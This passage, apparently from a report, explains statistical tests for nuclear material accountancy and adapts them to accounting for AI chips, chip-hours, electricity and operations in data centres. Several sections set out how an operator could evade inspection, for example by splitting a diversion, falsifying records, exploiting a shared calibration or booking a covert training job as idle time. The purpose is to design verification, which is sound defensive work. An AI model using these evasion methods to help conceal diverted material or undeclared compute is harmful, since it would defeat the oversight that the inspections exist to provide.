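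Avenhaus and Zamir also studied a two-period game in which the inspector suffers an extra loss for material diverted in period 1 without an immediate alarm. The operator also sees the first balance and may abandon the diversion plan if continuing looks too risky. They could not solve the equations in general, so they computed equilibria in which the operator either stays honest or follows one diversion plan.

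In one set of cases the two balances are equally precise, their correlation is −0.6, and the operator loses twice as much from an alarm as it would gain from an undetected diversion. When the loss from late detection is small (5 per cent of the loss from an undetected diversion, if all the material was taken in period 1), the solution is almost the same as before: the operator takes half in each period and the inspector relies on the sum of the balances. When that loss rises to 60 per cent, the inspector roughly halves the threshold for an alarm after period 1, and the operator responds by taking only 32 per cent of the material in that period. The false-alarm probability rises from 8 to nearly 11 per cent, while the detection probability barely changes, from 39 to 40 per cent. The main drawback of earlier alarms is therefore that more of them are false. The operator never uses the option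 to retreat in these equilibria.

Over a long sequence of balance periods, even the criterion for judging a test becomes uncertain. If testing goes on indefinitely, almost any procedure will eventually accuse an honest operator, so the total probability of a false alarm is of little use. Avenhaus and Okada show that, if the sequence is endless and payoffs change exponentially with time, the inspector can judge a test by its average run lengths, meaning the average number of periods until an alarm when the operator is honest and when it is diverting. However, Avenhaus and colleagues note that no counterpart of the Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the test that detects diversion soonest for a given interval between false alarms. They also object to open-ended testing on practical grounds, because a safeguards authority has to declare at regular intervals that nothing is missing.

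### Near-real-time accounting

Near-real-time accounting means closing balances typically every day or week, without waiting for an annual shutdown. *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) describes it as relying mostly on measured shipments and receipts, with a varying ability to measure what is inside the process. Few plants have an instrument on every vessel. Where there is none, the operator uses engineering estimates or infers the contents from past differences.

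At the Thorp plant, tubes in the tanks measured the volume of solution every few seconds, but the plutonium concentration was measured much less often, so full balances came less than once a week. The roughly daily balances in between were weaker because they inferred the concentration from the density of the solution. Somebody who replaced stolen solution with another liquid of the right density could have passed these checks, at least until the next direct measurement of concentration.

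One way to test frequent balances is to keep the annual decision and use the extra data only at the end of the year. Burr and colleagues call this period-driven testing, and note that it loses power when a diversion crosses the boundary between periods. For example, suppose an annual test has a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss of 3.29 sigma. If the operator takes half of that amount in December and half in January, each year's test has a 50 per cent chance of detecting its half, and the chance that at least one test succeeds is only about 75 per cent if their errors are independent. The sum test's guarantee holds only for a diversion that begins and ends within the sequence of balances. Data-driven testing instead involves deciding after each balance whether to raise an alarm or continue, and *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* (2013) considers this the appropriate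 approach for near-real-time accounting.

### The cumulative test

The most direct way to speed up the sum test is to check the running total after every balance. The cumulative test, usually called CUMUF, raises an alarm as soon as the total exceeds the threshold for that period. The inspector has to keep the overall probability of a false alarm across all the checks within the permitted alpha, so each threshold must be stricter than it would be for a single test.

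Testing before the final period can lower the detection probability only slightly. Avenhaus and colleagues worked out a case with two balances in which the sum test, applied only at the end, detects the loss with a probability of 95 per cent. The cumulative test reaches 94 per cent if the operator splits the loss evenly, and 93 per cent if it takes everything in period 2. The operator does best to wait for the last period, because material taken earlier would count in every test. They also show that an inspector who cares only about the guaranteed detection probability should save the entire alpha for the final test, which makes it the sum test. An inspector who wants the chance of an early alarm therefore has to accept a lower guaranteed probability.

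### Independent residuals (SITMUF)

Another approach removes the correlation before testing. The inspector predicts each balance from the earlier ones, subtracts the prediction, and divides the remainder by its standard deviation. The resulting residuals, called SITMUF (standardised, independently transformed MUF), are independent and each have a standard deviation of 1.

In the three-period example the residual for period 1 is MUF₁/3. The prediction for period 2 is −4/9 of MUF₁, so the remainder is MUF₂ + (4/9) MUF₁, with a standard deviation of 2.69 kg instead of 3. At the end of period 1 the inspector has two figures for the stock, the book value with a variance of 5 and the measured value with a variance of 4. A weighted average uses the information in both and has a variance of only 2.2. Starting period 2 from this average gives exactly the remainder above, an interpretation that Avenhaus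 and colleagues trace to K. B. Stewart's work in 1958.

Testing the three residuals one by one, again with an overall alpha of 5 per cent, detects the equilibrium split with a probability of 57 per cent and a loss of 8 kg in period 2 with a probability of 87 per cent. This is much better than testing the raw balances separately, but the result for the equilibrium split is still well below the sum test's 78 per cent. The shortfall comes from judging each residual alone. The transformation loses no information, since the inspector can recover the original balances from the residuals.

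### Page's test

Page's test, which comes from industrial quality control, accumulates small excesses but forgets apparent gains. It can run on any series, and inspectors most commonly apply it to the SITMUF residuals. If y is the latest value, the statistic P becomes

new P = the larger of (old P + y − k) and 0

and an alarm sounds when P exceeds a limit h. Suppose k is 0.5 and the residuals are 0.2, 1.4, 1.1, −0.3 and 1.9. P is then 0, 0.9, 1.5, 0.7 and 2.1. None of the residuals is alarming alone, but together they push the statistic upwards. Because P cannot fall below zero, a run of apparent gains in spring does not build up a credit against which someone could steal in the autumn, as it does in a cumulative total.

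According to *Page's trend test*, part of Sandia National Laboratories' documentation for the accounting program MAPIT, a small value of the constant k makes the test better suited to slow losses, and a large value makes it better suited to abrupt ones. The rule of thumb is to set k at half the loss one wants to detect, measured in standard deviations. An inspector may also run two such tests side by side.

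An operator who knows k can take little enough in each period to keep the average residual below it. If the three-period plant ran for 60 periods and the operator took 0.4 kg in each, every residual would rise by about 0.4 on average once the series had settled down. Because this is below a k of 0.5, the statistic would still tend to drift back to zero, although chance might carry it over the limit. By the end the operator would have taken 24 kg. The sum test, whose standard deviation over 60 periods is 8.2 kg, would detect that total with a probability of about 90 per cent.

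### Sudden and gradual losses compared

Avenhaus and colleagues compared these tests on a model reprocessing plant that handles 10 tonnes of plutonium in 200 working days. They closed a balance every five working days and followed 60 of them, or a year and a half of operation, with an overall false alarm probability of 5 per cent. The standard deviation is 4 kg for one balance, and would be about 20 kg for the total of all 60 if all the errors were independent. But the model plant never recalibrates its instruments, so the same systematic errors enter every balance and the standard deviation of the total is 154 kg. Neighbouring balances are slightly positively correlated because the shared calibration errors outweigh the effect of sharing a stocktake. The diversion is then hardest to detect when almost the same amount is taken in each period.

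The entries are the probabilities of an alarm by the sixtieth balance.

| Loss | Cumulative test | Page's test on raw balances | Residuals one by one | Page's test on residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kg, least detectable split (nearly even over all 60 periods) | 8.5% | 9.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| 50 kg, evenly over periods 1–40 | 12% | 9% | 39% | 99.8% |
| 50 kg, evenly over periods 11–50 | 7% | 9% | 25% | 96% |
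| 50 kg, in eight portions, every fifth period from period 11 | 6% | 9% | 62% | 95% |
| 50 kg, in two blocks of six periods | 7% | 9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 500 kg, least detectable split | 90% | 94% | 22% | 26% |

Which kind of test works better depends on the size and timing of the loss. Tests on residuals detect a loss of 50 kg of plutonium nearly every time if it is abrupt, and Page's version also does so if the loss is gradual but starts or stops within the sequence. But if the loss continues from the first balance to the last, tests on residuals do no better than chance at 50 kg and usually miss even 500 kg. Tests on raw balances detect the 500 kg loss but hardly respond to 50 kg in any pattern.

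Calibration errors can hide a steady theft. The model's systematic error in measuring inputs is 1 per cent, or about 2.5 kg in each five-day period, so a theft of 0.8 kg per period looks exactly like a small calibration error. When the theft begins in period 11, the first ten balances provide a rough estimate of that error, and the change stands out against it. When the theft runs from period 1 to period 40, the estimate includes the theft, so the residual tests react only when it stops. In that case, Page's test on residuals gave its alarm at balance 50 on average, about ten balances after the theft ended.

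Even the successful alarms were fairly slow. For blocks of losses starting in period 20, testing the residuals one by one gave an alarm at balance 22 on average. For a steady loss starting in period 21, Page's test on residuals took until balance 31 or 32. In both cases about 12 to 14 kg had been lost by then, which is more than one significant quantity. The delay for the steady loss was about 50 working days, longer than the IAEA's one-month goal for detection.

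Avenhaus and colleagues conclude that no test is best for every pattern, and recommend combining one based on cumulative sums with one based on residuals. They warn against running every available test at once, since each adds false alarms. With two tests, the inspector can give each a false-alarm probability of 2.5 per cent, which keeps the total at or below 5 per cent. In the three-period example, this lowers the sum test's detection probability from 78 to 67 per cent, though the other test may make up some of the loss. The loss is reasonable if an early alarm has value, but under the payoffs of the original game the inspector would gain nothing in return.

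The residuals also need an accurate Σ, because their weights are calculated from it. The running total can be calculated without Σ, but its thresholds depend on it. In the three-period example, if the inspector believes the stock error is 2 kg when it is 3 kg, the sum test's false-alarm probability is 12 per cent instead of 5. Burr and Hamada, in *Bayesian Updating of Material Balances Covariance Matrices Using Training Data*, call Σ the key quantity that determines the probability of detecting a loss. In 1985 Avenhaus and colleagues left open how much errors in Σ affect the residual tests.

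An operator who knows about the combined tests will avoid the abrupt patterns and steal at a constant rate from the start. Stealing 50 kg over 300 working days in this way still yields a significant quantity every 48 days. The sum test would detect it with a probability of 9 per cent, and closing the balance every day would not change this. If the plant recalibrated after every balance, the calibration errors would be independent, and Avenhaus and colleagues put the standard deviation of the total at 21 kg instead of 154 kg. The sum test would then detect the same 50 kg with a probability of about 78 per cent.

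## What if the operator falsifies the records?

The tests so far assume that the records are truthful, so any stolen plutonium appears in the MUF. An operator willing to falsify records can still leave the loss in the MUF and hope that the inspector takes it for measurement error. It can also alter the records so that the MUF looks normal and hope that the inspector does not notice, or it can combine the two.

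### Why the inspector subtracts D

To calculate the difference statistic, D, the inspector measures a random sample of n items from a group of N and subtracts each result from the operator's figure for the same item. Then

D for the group = N × average difference in the sample

If the operator's figures for 50 out of a group of 1,000 cans exceed the inspector's by an average of 8 g per can, the estimated overstatement for the group is 8 kg. The inspector then combines the estimates for all groups as in the balance, adding those for opening stock and receipts and subtracting those for shipments and closing stock. The result, D, estimates the operator's MUF minus the MUF that the inspector would have found by measuring everything. Subtracting D from the operator's MUF gives the inspector's own estimate, MUF − D.

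The IAEA's *Safeguards Technical Manual* (1982) shows how different methods of concealment affect these figures. The table below applies its scenarios to the small plant, which started the year with 60 kg, received 300 kg and shipped 290 kg. The operator has taken 8 kg, so 62 kg remain. The table values are in kilograms and ignore measurement errors.

| What the operator falsifies | MUF | D | MUF − D |
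|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Records closing stock as 70 | 0 | −8 | 8 |
| Records shipments as 292 and closing stock as 65 | 3 | −5 | 8 |
| Records opening stock as 52 | 0 | −8 | 8 |
| Records opening stock as 52 and closing stock as 59 | 3 | −5 | 8 |

In the last row, the operator worries that the inspector will notice the understated opening stock. It therefore understates the closing stock too, to make the discrepancy look like the error of a scale that always reads low.

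MUF − D is 8 kg every time, because each kilogram that a false record removes from MUF also lowers D by one kilogram. This holds only for material that inspectors have a chance to measure. If the operator hides a delivery from the inspector and also leaves it out of the books, neither MUF nor D changes. To catch this, the inspector has to compare the plant's receipts with the supplier's shipping records.

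### How accurate is MUF − D?

The IAEA's variance formula assumes that the measurement errors average zero, have known variances, and are independent except where operator and inspector share a source of error:

variance of (MUF − D) = variance of D − variance of MUF + 2V₀

V₀ is the part of the MUF's variance that comes from shared systematic errors, for instance because both parties use the same sampling equipment. It may seem odd to subtract a variance, but the operator's measurement errors enter both the MUF and D, and partly cancel when the inspector takes one from the other. For a single group of items the formula becomes

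N(N/n − 1)s² + (N²/n)t² + N²q²

where s and t are the standard deviations of the operator's and the inspector's random errors per item, and q is that of the inspector's systematic error. The operator's systematic error has dropped out. If the inspector measures every item, n equals N and the operator's random error drops out too.

For a plant that makes mixed uranium and plutonium fuel, the IAEA calculates standard deviations of 3.3 kg of plutonium for the MUF, 5.2 kg for D and 4.6 kg for MUF − D. If the errors are normally distributed and alpha is 5 per cent, the chances of detecting a loss of 8 kg are as follows.

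| Test | All 8 kg left in the MUF | All 8 kg hidden in the records | Split that is hardest for this test to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUF alone | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| D alone | 5% | 45% | 5% |
| MUF and D separately, alpha 2.5% each | 70% | 36% | 29% |
| MUF − D | 54% | 54% | 54% |

The third row comes closest to the official procedure. As *Nuclear material accountancy and data verification (the muf-d-problem)* describes it, inspectors first compare the operator's data with their own and, if they find no significant difference, use the operator's data for the balance. An operator can exploit this by leaving about 2 kg in the MUF and hiding about 6 kg in the records, so that neither figure looks alarming. Under MUF − D, the operator gains nothing by splitting the loss. The IAEA manual cites a general proof that MUF − D has an advantage over separate tests.

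The two separate tests are not independent, because the operator's errors enter both statistics. In *Material Accountability and Its Verification*, Avenhaus and Nakicenovic derived exact formulas for such a pair and found in a realistic case that ignoring the correlation was a good approximation. Here it would change the 29 per cent to 28.

Mathematically, this is the game of the several balance periods again, with the MUF and −D in place of two periods. The operator divides M between two quantities, and the inspector protects against every division by adding them with equal weights. The formula for the least detectable split also carries over. It tells the operator to leave

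M × V₀ / variance of (MUF − D)

in the MUF and to hide the rest by falsification. At the mixed-fuel plant that means 0.85 kg in the MUF and 7.15 kg in the records. If the two parties share no errors at all, V₀ is zero and the operator should hide everything in the records. The MUF then looks just like an honest plant's.

MUF − D is the best test only for a single balance period. Over a sequence of periods, *Verification of the near real time accountancy data* finds that the inspector should weight MUF and D by their variances, partly because false records must stay consistent from one period to the next.

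### Should the inspector use the reports at all?

In *On the Relevance of Reported Data for Material Balance Verification*, Avenhaus and Canty consider the simplest case, a single balance period in which nothing legitimately enters or leaves the stock. They conclude that an inspector who can measure everything should draw up the balance from their own data and ignore the operator's reports.

Two measurements are usually better than one, but averaging the operator's balance with the inspector's can make a loss harder to detect if the operator falsifies the reports. Suppose the two balances have independent errors of 3 kg each, and the operator has taken 8 kg. With an alpha of 5 per cent, the inspector's balance alone detects the loss with a probability of 85 per cent. If the operator's reports were truthful, averaging the two balances would raise this to 98 per cent. But the operator can falsify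 the reports by 8 kg, so that the reported loss is zero on average. The expected loss in the averaged balance is then only 4 kg, and the detection probability falls to 60 per cent.

An inspector who knew exactly how the operator falsifies its records could find a better way to combine the two balances. The operator's best reply is to make its reports look the same whether or not it has diverted material, by falsifying them by the full amount it took. The reports then contain no evidence either way, so the best test gives them no weight, even if the operator's instruments are far better than the inspector's.

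Avenhaus and Canty also consider an inspector who can verify only part of the data. This inspector needs the reports, because the only other way to estimate the unmeasured items is to extrapolate from the sample. If the true contents of 1,000 containers vary with a standard deviation of 50 g, an inspector who weighed 100 of them and multiplied the average by 1,000 would know the total only to within about 4.8 kg, mostly because the sampled containers might happen to be fuller or emptier on average than the rest.

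If the operator has supplied a figure for each container, the inspector can compare it with a new measurement of the same container. An unusually full container raises both measurements equally, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. If each party weighs a container with a random error of 4 g, correcting the reported total by the sampled differences gives an estimate with a standard deviation of about 0.55 kg, nearly nine times smaller than without the container figures.

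The operator can still falsify the reports, but doing so is now risky because it has to commit to 1,000 separate figures before knowing which ones the inspector will check. The reports add nothing if the inspector measures every container, but they let an inspector who measures only a sample use the results to judge the rest.

### A little in every record, or a lot in a few

An operator who wants to hide the removal of 8 kg from 1,000 containers could overstate the contents of each by 8 g, or empty 20 containers of 0.4 kg each and record them as full. *Sampling for the Verification of Materials Balances* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Goeres, 1983) analysed both approaches with data from the NUKEM plant at Hanau in Germany, which made fuel from highly enriched uranium.

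Suppose the inspector measures 50 of the 1,000 containers and raises an alarm if D is too large, with an alpha of 5 per cent. The difference between the two parties' measurements of a container has a random error of 14 g, which gives D a standard deviation of about 2 kg. The table ignores systematic errors.

| Total hidden in the records | Detection probability, spread over all records | Detection probability, containers emptied completely |
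|---|---|---|
| 1.2 kg | 15% | 18% |
| 2 kg | 26% | 26% |
| 4 kg | 64% | 43% |
| 8 kg | 99% | 66% |

The operator should spread a small falsification across many containers and concentrate a large one by emptying a few. Both strategies have the same expected effect on D, but when containers are emptied, the actual effect depends more on which ones are sampled. There is a 35 per cent chance that the sample includes none of the 20 empty containers, in which case the falsification has no effect on D. Each empty container sampled adds 8 kg to the apparent overstatement. The gamble is attractive when a spread falsification would probably set off the alarm. When the amount is small enough to be hidden by measurement errors, the operator has no reason to take the risk.

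Under a normal approximation, Avenhaus and colleagues find that the operator changes strategy at a detection probability of 50 per cent. In the example the change comes earlier, at about 2 kg, because D is far from normally distributed when a sample contains only one or two empty containers. Since inspectors usually aim for more than 50 per cent, they expect the operator to concentrate the falsification in most cases of interest.

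An inspector who had planned for the spread falsification would therefore believe that the test was 99 per cent effective when it was 66 per cent effective. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic* (1987) warns that calculated detection probabilities can be far too high if they assume normality and the variance that would apply without falsification. To allow for this, the IAEA assumes in planning that falsification quadruples the random variance of D. That is about right if the operator alters half the records, each by 3.5 times the random error. In the example, emptying 20 containers raises the variance about sixteenfold, so a larger safety factor for D is not enough, and the inspector needs a separate check for gross falsification.

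In *Optimal Data Verification Tests*, Avenhaus, Battenberg and Falkowski (1991) study which test an inspector should use to detect falsified data. In their game, the operator reports a set of data, and the inspector measures a sample and then accepts the data or declares them false. They prove that the D-test, which adds up the differences between reported and measured values, is optimal if the inspector measures all the items or only one. For sample sizes in between, they show that it is optimal when the total falsification is low. But they report strong numerical evidence that another test does better when the inspector checks two records out of three and the total falsification is high.

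Neyman–Pearson reasoning explains this pattern. If the inspector measures every item with equal precision, the operator cannot count on altered records going unchecked. It does best to alter all records by the same amount, and the best test against equal alterations adds up the differences between records and measurements. The same applies when the inspector measures only a sample and the total amount falsified is low, because the operator then prefers to spread it out. If the operator has concentrated a large total in one record, the sum also includes the measurement errors of the unaltered records, which makes the falsification harder to detect. The inspector should then look at each difference individually.

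Replacing the D-test with a better test may raise the probability of detection only slightly. Suppose there are three records, the inspector checks two of them, and each difference has a standard deviation of 1. The operator falsifies a total of 5.5, always in the same direction. The D-test does worst when the whole amount is in one record, and then detects it with a probability of 67.5 per cent. A test that raises an alarm if either difference is large guarantees 68.3 per cent. Most misses occur because the inspector didn't check the altered record, and no test can correct for that. For large falsifications, the inspector gains much more from a larger sample than from a better test.

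### How many containers must the inspector check?

Suppose a store has 1,000 containers, each holding at most 0.4 kg of plutonium, and the goal quantity is 8 kg. An operator who conceals the whole amount by gross falsification has to alter at least

r = 8 / 0.4 = 20 records

An inspector who checks an empty container that is recorded as full will always notice, and finding one counts as detection. The inspector therefore misses the diversion only if the sample includes none of the 20.

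With a random sample of n out of N, the chance that a particular altered container is outside the sample is 1 − n/N. If it is, the chance for the next one is slightly smaller, because one of the unsampled places is already taken. The probability that all r are outside is therefore at most

(1 − n/N)^r

Setting this equal to the accepted miss probability, beta, and solving for n gives

n = N(1 − beta^(1/r))

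For a beta of 5 per cent, beta^(1/20) is 0.861 and n is 139.1, so about 139 checks give a 95 per cent chance of detection. The IAEA's manual always rounds up, here to 140. The formula slightly overstates the number of checks needed because it treats the draws as independent. An exact calculation shows that 138 are enough. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing* finds that an exact calculation saves at most three items in all cases relevant to safeguards.

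The number of checks depends heavily on how many records the operator must alter.

| Records the operator must alter, out of 1,000 | Checks for 95% detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 950 |
| 5 | 451 |
| 20 | 140 |
| 100 | 30 |

Large containers therefore take a lot of work to verify. The stock at Hanau included 53 containers of uranium hexafluoride with an average of 7.26 kg of uranium-235 each. An operator could hide a significant quantity of 25 kg by falsifying the records for only four of them, and an inspector would have to check 28 of the 53 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one of the four. The formula should also use the largest amount a container can hold. If the inspector used the average and some containers held much more, the operator could hide the same quantity in fewer containers and the sample would be too small.

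The number of containers an inspector must check grows with the size of the store, whereas an opinion poll can use much the same sample size for a city as for a country. If the store had 10,000 containers and the goal were still 8 kg, the operator would still need to alter 20 records, and the inspector would still have to check about 14 per cent of the containers, or roughly 1,400.

The IAEA shows that the operator gains nothing by spreading the falsification over several groups of items if the inspector has planned each group's sample to detect the full goal quantity M there. An operator who hides an amount M₁ in one group escapes detection there with a probability of about beta^(M₁/M). To escape altogether, the operator has to escape in every group, so these probabilities are multiplied. The hidden amounts total M, so the exponents add up to 1 and the overall miss probability is again beta.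 Treating the problem as a game between operator and inspector gives nearly the same sample sizes. Under both methods, the inspector checks each group roughly in proportion to the material it contains.

This sampling rule is an example of attribute sampling, which classifies each item as acceptable or defective. Avenhaus and Krieger (2011) note in *Unannounced Interim Inspections* that models of attribute sampling consider only missed detections, whereas variable sampling, which uses the measured values, also produces false alarms. In practice, a typing error can make a full container look defective, so even in attribute sampling, inspectors need to investigate an apparent defect before accusing the operator.

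The check must also be able to detect an altered item. Tipping a container to feel its weight might reveal that it is half empty, but not that a fifth of its contents is missing. An operator who knows how crude the check is can take slightly less than the detectable amount from each container and alter more of them. If the check detects only losses above 20 per cent, the operator can take almost 80 g from each of about 100 containers. The inspector then needs a more accurate instrument, but has to use it on only about 30 containers.

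If the operator takes 8 g from every container, perhaps no single comparison will be conclusive, and the inspector will have to rely on D. More checks reduce the random error of D but not its systematic error. The store holds up to 400 kg, so a calibration error with a standard deviation of 1 per cent contributes a standard deviation of 4 kg to D. Even after measuring all 1,000 containers, the inspector would have at most a 64 per cent chance of detecting the 8 kg loss through D.

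### If the operator knows the sample

The 95 per cent figure assumes that the operator has to choose which records to alter before it knows which ones the inspector will check. If it learns the list of 140 containers in advance, it can leave those records truthful and alter 20 of the remaining 860. The detection probability then drops to zero, and D also fails to reveal the falsification, because the sampled differences contain only measurement error.

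Partial knowledge can do as much damage. If inspectors never check the top shelf because it is hard to reach, the operator needs only 20 containers there. An operator that receives the list of chosen containers a day before the visit could refill them with material from the others, which is almost as bad.

Announcing the test in advance did not hurt the inspector in the earlier games, nor does it here, as long as the inspector announces only the sample size and the rule for raising an alarm. The inspector should draw the sample after the operator has handed over the records, and the operator must not be able to move material between the draw and the check. The same order matters when sampling the records of an AI training run.

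### If both sides use the same calibration

For the NUKEM calculations, Avenhaus and colleagues assumed that the operator and the inspector used the same instruments, or at least the same type, but treated their measurement errors as independent. Independence is plausible for two instruments of the same type that are calibrated separately, but wrong if both parties use a single scale or two scales adjusted to the same faulty reference weight.

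A shared error cancels in D because it affects both measurements of an item equally, so close agreement between operator and inspector shows only that the scale gives consistent readings. The error remains in MUF − D, which is why V₀ appears in the variance formula. But if nobody has tampered with the calibration, sharing it does not make MUF − D less accurate, because an inspector with a separate scale of the same quality would introduce a systematic error of the same size, and the operator's own would cancel.

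Falsification is most dangerous when the operator controls the calibration of a scale that the inspector also uses. Suppose each of the 1,000 containers holds 0.4 kg at the opening stocktaking. The operator then takes 8 g from each one and adjusts the reference weight so that the scale reads about 2 per cent too high. At the closing stocktaking the containers hold 392 kg, but the operator records 400 kg, and an inspector using the same scale also gets 400 kg. MUF, D and MUF − D are all close to zero, even if the inspector checks every container. The inspector needs a reference standard that the operator has not been able to adjust. An operator who discovered that the shared scale had drifted upwards since the opening stocktaking could exploit the error in the same way, without adjusting anything.

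## Which computing quantities can be put into a balance?

A plutonium balance depends on the fact that plutonium does not vanish and stays in place unless someone moves it, so an inspector who doubts a record can measure the container again. A similar account for a data centre could cover chips, chip-hours, electricity or operations. Of these, only chips persist and stay in place as plutonium does, but a count of chips does not show what computations they ran.

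### Chips

AI chips can be counted individually, like sealed fuel assemblies, so the number on site should match the records exactly. If the records list 1,000 chips and inspectors find 950, either 50 chips have left the site or the records are wrong.

For nuclear material, the operator draws up a physical inventory listing, an itemised list of everything at the facility. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes a "Hardware Inventory Report" as the counterpart for data centres. The operator would submit it in confidence, listing the chips, servers, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no central body has the power to demand such reports. Counting the hardware is simpler. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of verification methods (2026), in-person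 inspections could start almost immediately with current technology if states granted access.

Export controls already provide some experience of accounting for chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how inspectors for the US Bureau of Industry and Security could compare the chips at a site with its inventory records and check the serial numbers of a random sample. The bureau's own records would not be enough, because export filings show cumulative shipments (the receipts in a balance) but not later shipments or what is at a site now (the closing stock). Certain approved data centres abroad must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but the general record-keeping rules do not require such logs.

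The sampling rule for plutonium containers also works for chips. If an operator has replaced 50 of 1,000 chips with dummies, an inspector who checks 59 at random has a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one dummy. The inspector must then be able to tell it from a real chip. In 2026, US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald report that the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. An inspector who only read serial numbers would have found no discrepancy, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the equipment works and examining the labels for tampering.

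### Chip-hours

A chip that is available for a month provides the same number of chip-hours whether or not anybody uses it. The operator cannot save the unused hours of a quiet weekend for a busy Monday, so the balance has no opening or closing stock. The hours spent on jobs, idle time and downtime always add up to the capacity, which is the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period. The inspector has to find out whether the operator has put each hour in the right category.

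Baker and colleagues expect chip-hours to be fairly easy to count, since the industry already uses them for billing. An inspector could install electricity meters on each server's power supply and protect them with cameras and tamper-evident packaging. Billing records are another source, and Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, consider it very difficult or impossible for a cloud company's customers to alter them. This helps when the cloud company checks its customers, but much less when an inspector checks the cloud company, which writes the bills itself.

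An operator with an undeclared job has to record its chip-hours as something else, and idle time is a convenient choice. A power meter can expose this, because a server draws considerably more power when it is working than when it is idle. But the meter has to have been running during the hours being checked, and the operator must not have been able to alter its record.

### Electricity

Energy is conserved, and almost all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. A site can store a little electricity in batteries and generate more from fuel, so the inspector has to include both in the balance. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and comparing the meter readings with the cooling equipment and the heat the site gives off.

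Closing the energy balance shows how much electricity the site used, but not what the electricity was used for. Kimpson and colleagues point out that an operator running a covert job can choose its number format, the numbers it works on and how far the data has to travel, and that a power meter cannot determine any of these. These choices affect how many operations the operator gets from each kilowatt-hour.

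A few standard meters may be enough for a whole data centre, but they also measure ordinary processors, network equipment and cooling. The inspector has to estimate and subtract all of these, and each estimate adds error. Metering the AI chips separately avoids the subtraction but may require changes to the server design.

### Operations

Laws and proposals often set thresholds as total numbers of operations, so operations would be the most direct quantity to account for. They are also the least like plutonium, because they leave no stock to measure. The trained model remains, but an inspector cannot tell from the file alone how many operations went into it.

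AI chips contain performance counters that record quantities such as the number of instructions executed. Heim and colleagues note that reading them may require a tool from the chip's manufacturer. The counters are inside the operator's machines, so an inspector who suspects the operator needs some reason to trust them. An inspector without counters can estimate operations from chip-hours or electricity, but needs a conversion rate. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation varies from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of a chip's peak, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software. The same number of chip-hours can therefore represent very different amounts of computation.

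Re-execution partly makes up for the missing stock, because the inspector can count the operations in the repeat to find how many the declared job needed. This count does not show whether the site also ran another job.

| Quantity | Conserved? | Can it be stored? | Who measures it? | What does the operator declare? | What could a discrepancy mean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | Yes | Operator and inspector count them | Serial numbers, deliveries and removals | Removed chips, replicas or a bookkeeping error |
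| Chip-hours | Capacity always equals work plus idle time plus downtime | No | Operator's billing system, inspector's meters | Jobs, idle time and downtime | An undeclared job, poor records or an inefficient declared job |
| Electricity | Yes | A little, in batteries | Utility, operator and inspector | Energy used by jobs and other equipment | Undeclared work, inefficient work or a wrong estimate for cooling |
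| Operations | No | No | Counters on the chips, or estimates from other readings | Operations in each job | Undeclared work, repeated calculations or a wrong conversion rate |

### One customer's use or a whole site's balance

"Compute accounting" has two meanings. Heim and colleagues use it to mean estimating how much compute a customer consumed on a particular chip cluster. They start from a "compute budget", the computing power rented multiplied by the length of the rental. A theoretical estimate uses the chips' assumed speed and the billed hours, while an empirical estimate uses measurements such as how busy each chip's cores were.

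The result is an upper limit for any single job, because the customer may have divided the budget between several, but it can still show which customers deserve attention. Heim and colleagues calculate that performing 10^26 operations in 90 days would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 34 per cent utilisation, and few customers of any provider have access to that many. They also propose recording the rate of computation, since a customer could stay below a limit on the total by training part of a model with one provider and continuing with another.

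Baker and colleagues want to compare a site's "sources of compute" with its "uses of compute" to find out whether verified declarations explain nearly everything the site did or could have done. In nuclear terms, this is closing the balance, and it requires declarations for nearly everything the site did and a way to verify them. Heim and colleagues estimate one entry in such a balance, for a single customer, and need no declaration from that customer.

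A provider checking that no customer has exceeded a threshold should estimate each customer's use on the high side. But in a balance, a high estimate for a declared job would leave room to hide another job, so the inspector should estimate the compute available on the high side and the compute needed for the declared jobs on the low side. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an honest operator may then be unable to account for all its use.

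### The balance for 1,000 chips over one month

Capacity and declared jobs must be in the same unit. In chip-hours, the balance is

unaccounted compute = (number of chips × hours in the period) − downtime − verified idle time − chip-hours explained by verified jobs

Suppose a site has 1,000 chips for 30 days. The figures are invented.

| | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity: 1,000 chips × 720 hours | 720,000 |
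| Downtime: whole site off for 12 hours | −12,000 |
| Downtime: 10 faulty chips, 10 days each | −2,400 |
| Verified idle time | −45,600 |
| Verified training run: 600 chips for 25 days | −360,000 |
| Verified service to users: 300 chips for 29.5 days | −212,400 |
| Verified small experiments | −51,600 |
| **Unaccounted compute** | **36,000** |

The remainder is 5 per cent of capacity, equivalent to 50 chips working all month or the whole site working for 36 hours. It may have an innocent explanation, since engineers start runs that crash, test code for a few minutes and do not always keep records that an inspector can verify. An honest site would therefore usually have a positive remainder.

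If the chips are Nvidia A100s, 36,000 chip-hours amount to at most about 4 × 10^22 operations, far below the 10^26 that would take the entire site more than ten years at peak rate. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that distributed training could allow sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each to carry out a large run together. A hundred sites like the one in the example would together have 3.6 million unaccounted chip-hours a month, enough for 10^26 operations in about 25 months at peak rate. An inspector who tested each site separately might pass them all, so inspectors have to add up the unaccounted chip-hours across sites, as with the balance areas of a plutonium plant.

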